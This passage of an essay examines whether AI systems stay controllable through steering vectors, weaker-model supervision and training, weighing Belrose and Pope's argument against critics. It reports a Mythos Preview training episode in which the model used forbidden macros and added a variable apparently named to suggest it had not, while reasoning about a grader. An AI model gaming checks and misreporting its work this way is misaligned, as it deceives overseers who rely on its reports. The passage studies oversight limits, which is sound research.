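Steering has been tested only on systems that people can still evaluate reasonably well. Belrose and Pope extended their argument to systems that people can't evaluate well by claiming that each generation of AI under human control will help people control the next. This has already begun in a modest way. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, and AI investigators ran the audits of Mythos Preview. Such help makes it practical to repeat the search for vectors and settings for each new model.

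The transfer results fit the claim even better, since a vector from a model with 1.7 billion parameters controlled a model more than 100 times as large. But the steering strength did not transfer, so Vitenko had to tune it for each model on problems with known answers. The safe range was also narrow. At a strength of 1.5, the largest model used fewer tokens on ordinary problems with little loss in performance, but at 2 it hit the length limit in 39% of its attempts.

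If a system worked on problems too hard for people, they would have no answer key to use in tuning the vector. They could still tune it on easier problems, as Vitenko did, but the damage in his experiment was largest on the hardest ones. A weaker AI that helped with the tuning would have the same difficulty unless it could check work that it could not produce. This is sometimes possible, since checking a finished proof or running a program is often much easier than writing one, but there is no similar shortcut for judging whether a long-term plan is honest or wise.

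The transfer was also within one family of models. A new generation may have a different architecture and different training, and Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on Mythos Preview changed even between stages of its post-training. Soares warned in 2023 that a first theory of machine cognition tends to fail when conditions change. So far, the general method of contrasting two sets of activations has worked on every generation since, but researchers have often had to find new layers, strengths and features.

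Researchers can replace a steering vector only if they notice that it has failed. Marks's complaint about jailbreaks applies here, because he judged control by whether a behavior lasts under pressure the developer did not foresee. If a vector fails visibly, as when the text turns to nonsense, the current generation of models can help find a better one. If it fails only in situations that nobody tested, each generation may pass the flaw on to the next. Greenblatt, however, doubts whether steering adds much to fine-tuning. If ordinary training provides most of the control, developers could lose steering in future systems and still have their main method.

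The harder dispute is whether training itself will keep working. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argued that a sufficiently capable system with aims of its own would score well in training because it understood that it had to. A training episode from Mythos Preview shows a small part of this. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, apparently named to suggest that it had used none. Its activations contained unwritten reasoning about a grader. Anthropic calls such cases rare and did not test whether that reasoning caused the behavior.

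The episode weakens Belrose's claim that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because even an algorithm with access to every activation rewards a false label if the grader accepts it. But it does not show a lasting hidden aim, and cheating on one task is very different from planning against people. Suppressing evaluation awareness has small effects on deception and power-seeking. For now, this is more consistent with Belrose's expectation that networks don't tend to generalize deceptively than with her critics' fears.

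Reading a stronger model's activations, as well as steering them, would help a weaker model supervise it. Vitenko tested this too, using tools he had trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model to describe activations in the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models. Activations rebuilt from those descriptions captured 33–39% of the variation in the originals, compared with 63% in the small model. He then examined points where the small and large models had been given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The descriptions reflected this difference only weakly, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. They mostly described the shared text, but a supervisor would most need to know where the stronger model's next step differs from its own.
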